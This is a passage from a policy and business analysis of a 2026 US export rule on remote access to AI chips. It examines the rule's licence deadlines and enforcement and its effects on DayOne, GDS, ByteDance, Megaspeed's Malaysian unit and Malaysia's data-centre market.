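Data centres that already supplied Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days from 19 November, until about 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. An application still under review at that point would not be enough. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the 90 days as time for companies with pending chip sales, but BIS gave the period to data centres that want to continue an existing service.

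BIS says that operators without a licence at the deadline will "face future export restrictions". It could presumably refuse them new chips or add them to the Entity List. By contrast, the normal penalty for exporting or transferring chips without a required licence is up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An operator that raises its Chinese rentals above the limit after 19 November risks that penalty, because the change of use is a new transfer.

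It is less certain that BIS could punish an operator just for continuing an old service. The operator must obtain a licence, but its chips have not moved and their use has not changed, so a court might find no new export or transfer to penalise. The threat should still work against a neocloud that needs a new generation of chips every year or two, but it will matter less to a company that a smuggler set up for a single purchase.

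### Were some earlier rentals already illegal?

BIS also asserts in the rule that some earlier remote-access arrangements were already unlawful. Morrison Foerster calls these assertions "significant but contestable". Companies could therefore face penalties for services they began years before the rule.

The main evidence against it is BIS's letters of 2009 and 2014, which treated remote computing as a service outside the export rules. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the new rule narrows this position but does not entirely overturn it. Even supporters of the rule have described the earlier practice as a gap in the law. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, praising the United States for closing "loopholes", and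 McQue's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) uses the same word. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", which implies that those controls did not reach as far before.

BIS has a better argument in a smaller group of cases. On 13 May 2025, the day it announced the end of the Diffusion Rule, it published a policy statement on chips used to train AI models. It warned exporters that they might need a licence to supply a cloud company if they knew that the company would train models for Chinese customers and that the models would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The warning also covered cloud companies that began such work with chips they already owned, and US persons who helped them. Anyone who knowingly did this after May 2025 would struggle to claim that remote access was always lawful.

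The headquarters test might cover a few more cases. Since 2023 it has applied to chips "for" a Chinese company, and BIS could argue that this includes a cluster bought by a nominal buyer in Singapore if a Chinese company chose the machines, paid for them and had sole use of them. Neither argument applies to an ordinary neocloud that bought chips for its own business and rented some to a Chinese retailer. If BIS claims that such rentals were illegal, the neocloud would have a strong defence in BIS's old letters.

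The dispute also makes the February deadline awkward, because an operator applying for a licence must describe the service it wants to continue, and that description may give BIS evidence of what BIS considers a past violation. Companies in this position will need legal advice before they apply.

### The choice of countries and the difficulty of enforcement

BIS chose the five countries because it sees an "unacceptable risk" that buyers there will divert chips. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that BIS gives no country-by-country evidence and does not show how far new licences would reduce diversion, which better enforcement of existing rules might address. The objection is strongest for Brazil. Singapore and Malaysia are central to the investigation into Megaspeed, which US officials suspect of passing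 Nvidia chips to China, although one case does not show how common diversion is in either country.

A practical advantage of a destination requirement is that BIS can examine the buyer before the chips leave, when it can still easily refuse a licence. Once the chips are running in Johor, an inspector can count them but can't tell by looking at them who is using them. A Chinese customer may also rent them through a reseller in a third country, and the seller's records may show only the reseller. The rule therefore covers indirect access, but someone still has to trace that access to the actual customer.

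BIS has given much of this work to the industry by requiring data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to investigate their customers. It also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower status in the US export control system. These measures may make up for a shortage of inspectors, but they depend on BIS finding enough violations to make its threats credible. Bureaucracy Times points out that the rule leaves open how the government will measure success.

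The requirement for factories addresses another way around the controls, which is to design a powerful chip and have a foreign manufacturer produce it. Chipmakers and packaging companies must presume that certain advanced chips are meant for AI data centres unless they can show otherwise. The rule gives them fewer ways to show this when the designer, or its ultimate parent, is in a place for which AI chips require a licence.

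### Who wrote the rule

BIS (2026) said in its press release that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. BIS normally drafts the export regulations it enforces, and Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US research institute, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Shortly before the release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported, citing two people familiar with the process, that the Commerce Department was finalising the rule.

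The press release explains that the rule is meant to bring the treatment of remote access closer to that of physical shipments. It does not explain why other agencies wrote the rule. Their role probably does not affect the rule's validity, since BIS issued it under its own powers, but may affect how well it works. BIS officials must now interpret 132 pages that they say others wrote, and decide individual applications with little published guidance on which ones to approve.

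Johnson reports that the government also adopted the rule without first inviting comments, relying on the 2018 act. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, about a month before the deadline for existing services. Morrison Foerster suggests they focus on the 12,000,000 TPP limit and how linked sites are added up. As of early December, BIS did not appear to have amended the rule or published further guidance. EconoTimes reports that China's Commerce Ministry has threatened unspecified countermeasures.

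## What the rules mean for GDS, DayOne and their tenants

DayOne rents data-centre space in Johor and elsewhere to companies that install their own servers. It began as the overseas business of GDS Holdings, a data-centre operator based in Shanghai, and it still earns most of its revenue from one Chinese customer. GDS now owns less than a fifth of DayOne and could lose much of the value of that stake. DayOne itself could lose tenants, loans and its chance to list in New York.

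### From GDS International to DayOne

GDS founded DayOne in 2022 as GDS International, with headquarters in Singapore. Reuters (2025) reports that GDS owned 35.6 per cent of the company after outside investors put in $1.2 billion in December 2024. GDS stopped counting DayOne's results as part of its own and gave up the right to appoint most of DayOne's directors. DayOne (2024) announced that it would operate as an independent group, under its new name, from 1 January 2025.

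GDS's stake in DayOne has kept shrinking. DayOne bought back $385 million of its shares from GDS in January 2026, according to Cole (2026) in *DayOne Closes $4.5B Series C as GDS' Overseas Unit Eyes $20B IPO*, and GDS held about 19.9 per cent by late April. DayOne filed for a US share offering in October. GDS's stake is now 19.4 per cent, according to 杨 (2026) in *数据中心建造商 DayOne 冲刺纳斯达克*, which draws on that filing. The largest shareholders are now entities related to two investment firms, Coatue and Hillhouse, with about 19.5 per cent each.

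Explanations for the split differ. In DealStreetAsia's *Malaysia reins in data centre growth, complicating China's AI chip access*, DayOne's chief executive, Jamie Khoo, says the company always meant to separate from its parent because the two operate under different regulatory regimes. Lee Ting Han, who helps coordinate data-centre development for the Johor government, thought Chinese firms were "rebranding" to attract a wider range of customers at a time of trade tension.

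DayOne probably passes the headquarters test. DayOne (2026) gives Singapore as its headquarters, and no shareholder owns enough of it to be an obvious parent. GDS Holdings' *Announcement of the Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) accounts for DayOne by the equity method, which companies use for investments they can influence but do not control. Before the December 2024 funding round, DayOne would have failed the test because its parent was in Shanghai.

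William Huang, the chairman and chief executive of GDS, also chairs DayOne, which might make an exporter hesitate. His dual role does not make GDS the parent of DayOne, but an exporter checking for Chinese control would want to know how much voting power each DayOne shareholder has and where the company's directors make major decisions.

The answer matters less for DayOne than it would for a neocloud. When a tenant orders chips for a DayOne hall, the exporter has to check where the tenant is headquartered, because the tenant is the buyer. DayOne's own status would become important if it started buying servers and renting them out.

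### What GDS could lose

GDS rents out space and power in its Chinese data centres and leaves the servers to its customers. The remote access rule therefore affects it mainly through its DayOne shares. Cole reports that GDS valued them at more than $2.2 billion, using the price in DayOne's latest funding round. GDS's own market value was about $3.0 billion in late November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *GDS Holdings (GDS) Stock Price, News & Analysis*.

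If those figures are right, the rest of GDS, one of China's largest data-centre operators, is worth only $0.8 billion. GDS's heavy debts explain part of this low value, but investors probably also think the DayOne stake is worth less than $2.2 billion. If DayOne were worth half its funding-round price, GDS's stake would be worth about $1.1 billion less.

DayOne has also supplied most of GDS's recent profit. DoNews' *万国数据474亿有息负债压顶，靠DayOne赚了30亿、AI算力爆发主营利润却下滑* calculates that gains connected with DayOne made up RMB3.097 billion of GDS's RMB3.427 billion net profit in the first half of 2026. Part of this was cash from the January buyback, and another part was a "dilution gain", which GDS records when new investors pay a high enough price for DayOne shares, even if GDS sells none of its own.

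GDS cannot count on more such gains while DayOne's share offering is on hold. METROHK's *萬國數據季度轉盈為虧，蝕550萬* (2026) reports that GDS lost RMB5.5 million in the third quarter, after a profit of RMB712 million a year earlier, and that its share price had fallen by nearly 60 per cent in 2026. But the rule might help GDS's business in China if Chinese companies that can no longer rent Nvidia chips abroad switch to Chinese chips in data centres there.

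### What DayOne's tenants need

DayOne's revenue was $512 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. DayOne's filing attributes 69.2 per cent of this to an unnamed technology company with a leading short-video platform (cited in 郑, 2026, *字节撑起近七成生意，数据中心DayOne 赴美上市遇冷？*). The Information has identified the customer as ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. Oracle, the US cloud company, contributed about 15 per cent, according to 杨.

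The table applies the rules to four kinds of tenant in Malaysia. "The limit" is the 12,000,000 TPP, about 760 H100s, that a data centre may make available to Chinese companies without a licence.

| Tenant | What needs a US licence | What DayOne should find out |
|---|---|---|
| US cloud company | Rentals to Chinese companies above the limit, but not its own chip imports | Its ultimate parent, and whether Chinese companies use its machines |
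| Chinese platform running recommender systems | Any restricted chips it buys, but not access to another company's chips solely for recommendations | Who owns the chips, and whether the platform uses them for anything else |
| The same platform training models | Any restricted chips it buys, and rentals above the limit | How much computing power it uses, including at linked sites |
| Non-US neocloud reselling to Chinese customers | Its chip imports, and rentals above the limit | Its owners, the customers behind any reseller, and whether any of them is on the Entity List |

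Ownership of the chips matters most for ByteDance. DayOne's tenants normally bring their own servers, but ByteDance fails the headquarters test, so it needs a licence to buy H100s for a DayOne hall, even if it will use them only to recommend videos. The recommender exemption lifts the limit on rented computing power but doesn't remove the licence requirement. To use the exemption in a DayOne building, ByteDance would have to rent machines from another tenant, such as a US cloud company.

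杨 reports that by September 2026 ByteDance had booked 838 megawatts at DayOne sites in Malaysia, Thailand and Finland for its video and e-commerce businesses. Much of that work, such as storing and streaming video, can run on ordinary servers that the chip rules do not restrict. It is not public how many restricted chips are in those halls or who owns them. But ByteDance could reach the limit with only about one megawatt of rented H100s at a single site if it used them for anything other than recommendations.

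Saying that ByteDance trains AI models in DayOne's halls would be speculation. Alibaba is not a known tenant, although its demand has helped to drive data-centre construction in the region. Oracle is a known tenant and can bring chips into Malaysia without a destination licence, but its customers there are not known. If Oracle rented machines to ByteDance for training, ByteDance's use would count towards the limit, and Oracle would need the licence.

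DayOne can see who signed the lease, what equipment arrives and how much power it draws, but not what programs its tenants run. It would need customer lists and ownership records from its tenants, and a promise from each to report changes. New leases can require all of this, but most of DayOne's existing contracts run for 10 to 15 years, and tenants who signed before the rule may have no obligation to provide the information.

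These long contracts give DayOne some protection. Tenants owe rent whether or not they use the space, so a tenant that cannot get chips must generally keep paying. The protection is weaker if a lease lets the tenant leave when the law changes, or if the tenant was set up to serve Chinese customers and has no other income.

### Speedmatrix

Speedmatrix is the Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that gives Chinese customers remote access to Nvidia chips. US and Singapore authorities are investigating allegations that Megaspeed diverted chips into China. The allegations are unproven. Diverting chips would be more serious than renting them to Chinese companies, which was generally legal before November 2026.

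Speedmatrix had rented 18 megawatts from DayOne in Malaysia, according to unnamed people quoted in a Bloomberg report that Free Malaysia Today carried in *DayOne cuts ties with Malaysian Megaspeed unit following US chip curbs* (2026). *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms* (Faisal, 2026) reports that BIS filed a rule on 23 November 2026 adding Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and five related companies to the Entity List. Mustaffa says BIS cited a "significant risk" that the Malaysian companies were involved in diverting advanced hardware. BIS can list a company for such a risk without proving that the company broke the law.

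DayOne began contacting its lenders the next day. *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026), a fuller copy of the Bloomberg report, says that DayOne promised to formally end its relationship with Speedmatrix within 90 days, or by around late February 2027. The remote access rule also gives existing services 90 days to obtain a licence, but the Entity List restrictions still apply during that period.

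US law did not clearly require DayOne to remove its tenant Megaspeed, because a lease supplies space and power rather than chips. The Malaysian government had only advised landlords to stop serving the listed companies. Keeping Megaspeed would still have been a legal risk for DayOne, because US law bans knowingly servicing goods involved in a violation. DayOne also had a strong financial reason to act. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that investors would not reconsider its share offering until it cut every link with Megaspeed.

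DayOne's US IPO was already on hold. 钛媒体's *受数据中心及市场担忧影响，DayOne据悉暂缓美国IPO计划* reported the pause on 20 November, three days before BIS filed the Entity List rule, and attributed it to investors' doubts about data-centre valuations. DayOne had hoped to raise up to $5 billion. By late October it was considering $2.5 billion to $3 billion or a delay, 郑 reports, and two other data-centre companies, Firmus and AirTrunk, had also put off listings. Speedmatrix therefore did not cause the delay, but it could make a listing in 2027 harder.

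If each H100 draws 1.3 to 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server, 18 megawatts could power roughly 12,000 to 14,000 of them. That is 16 to 18 times the number that would reach the limit for Chinese customers. That many chips would also have used about a quarter of the 50,000 H100s that the Diffusion Rule allocated to Malaysia for three years.

This is an estimate of how many chips the electricity could support, and Speedmatrix may have installed a very different number. The halls could be partly empty or hold ordinary servers. If the 18 megawatts includes power for cooling, fewer chips would fit. Even so, Speedmatrix would have reached the limit by using only about 6 per cent of the capacity for H100s rented to Chinese customers.

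DayOne may be able to end the lease before it can clear the hall, because any servers that Speedmatrix has in the building will be difficult to relocate or sell. Another Malaysian landlord could take them only by ignoring the government's advice. Selling restricted servers to a Malaysian or Singaporean company in the same hall would require a US licence, and sending them abroad could require both a US licence and a Malaysian permit.

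### Bridge Data Centres and the lenders

Nine months earlier, in February 2026, another landlord had removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian buildings after the US government began investigating the company. That landlord was Bridge Data Centres, which belongs to the US investment firm Bain Capital. After the removal, US banks that had lent to Bridge's Malaysian business tightened the wording of their loan documents to protect themselves against possible violations of US law.

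Bridge acted because of an investigation, while DayOne waited for an Entity List designation. Bloomberg does not say when Speedmatrix's lease with DayOne began. If it was running by February, DayOne kept a tenant whose parent company Bridge had removed. If it began later, DayOne accepted a tenant that it should have questioned closely. DayOne may have had a reason to wait, because breaking a long lease over unproven allegations could have exposed it to a claim for damages.

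DayOne should be able to manage the lost rent, because Speedmatrix's 18 megawatts was about 2 per cent of the 962 megawatts DayOne had in service in September. Losing its banks' confidence would be much worse. In October seven banks provided another MYR15 billion for DayOne's Johor sites, bringing the financing to MYR30 billion, or about $7.3 billion (Hsiao, 2026, *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion*).

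DayOne needs this money because it is spending far more on expansion than its rents can cover. In the first half of 2026 it spent $3.11 billion on land, buildings and equipment, while its operations produced $14 million in cash. It raised $4.5 billion from private investors in its latest round, so it can carry on without a listing for some time. But 郑 notes that if DayOne has not listed by the end of 2030, a specified majority of shareholders can demand a formal process for investors to exit.

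Banks may therefore do more than BIS to change how landlords choose tenants. A lender can ask for a customer list before releasing the next part of a loan, and can withhold the money without proving that anyone broke the law. Bridge's banks have already moved in this direction. If DayOne's banks do the same, they will probably worry more about ByteDance, which pays most of the rent, than about Speedmatrix.

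### How much of Malaysia's boom is at risk

DayOne is large enough for its troubles to affect data-centre capacity across Singapore, Johor and the nearby Indonesian island of Batam. 凤凰网's *字节的算力供应商，要IPO了* (2026) reports that DayOne claimed in its filing to have about 33 per cent of the capacity that customers have booked there. Malaysia is also more exposed than its neighbours because in 2025 it had more than two-thirds of the capacity under construction in South-East Asia's five main growth markets, according to the consultancy DC Byte.

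Malaysia approved RM123.5 billion of data-centre and cloud investment across 86 projects in the first nine months of 2026. Mustaffa reports that the country's 117 data centres could need up to 23,500 megawatts. Most of that capacity must still be unbuilt, since Johor, the main data-centre hub, had only about 370 megawatts operating at the end of 2024.

The former project manager who thought up to half of South-East Asia's contracted future capacity might never be built told Mustaffa that some operators may have reserved large amounts of electricity early to lock in the price, with half of the capacity meant for Chinese customers. The region would lose that much only if almost all of this Chinese demand disappeared, so half looks like an upper limit.

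Other people in the industry told Mustaffa that data centres with established customers and a wider range of services might avoid the worst damage, because Malaysia also hosts computing for social media and online shopping. This work often doesn't need restricted chips, and the recommender exemption covers some of the work that does. Most of ByteDance's bookings with DayOne seem to be for this kind of work.

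American companies, which need no destination licence, could also take up some of the space. The United States is Malaysia's largest foreign investor, with about RM60 billion approved in the first nine months of 2026, compared with about RM38 billion from China. But a hall that DayOne designed for one customer in Johor may not suit another, and American cloud companies may prefer to build their own.

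Some of the planned capacity might never have been built. Shortages of power and water were already slowing Johor's growth in 2025, and a state committee had rejected about 30 per cent of data-centre applications by late 2024. If operators signed electricity contracts mainly to secure a good price, they would pay a penalty for cancelling but would not have to close a working data centre. The risk is greater for operators that have already borrowed money and started building for Chinese customers who need restricted chips.
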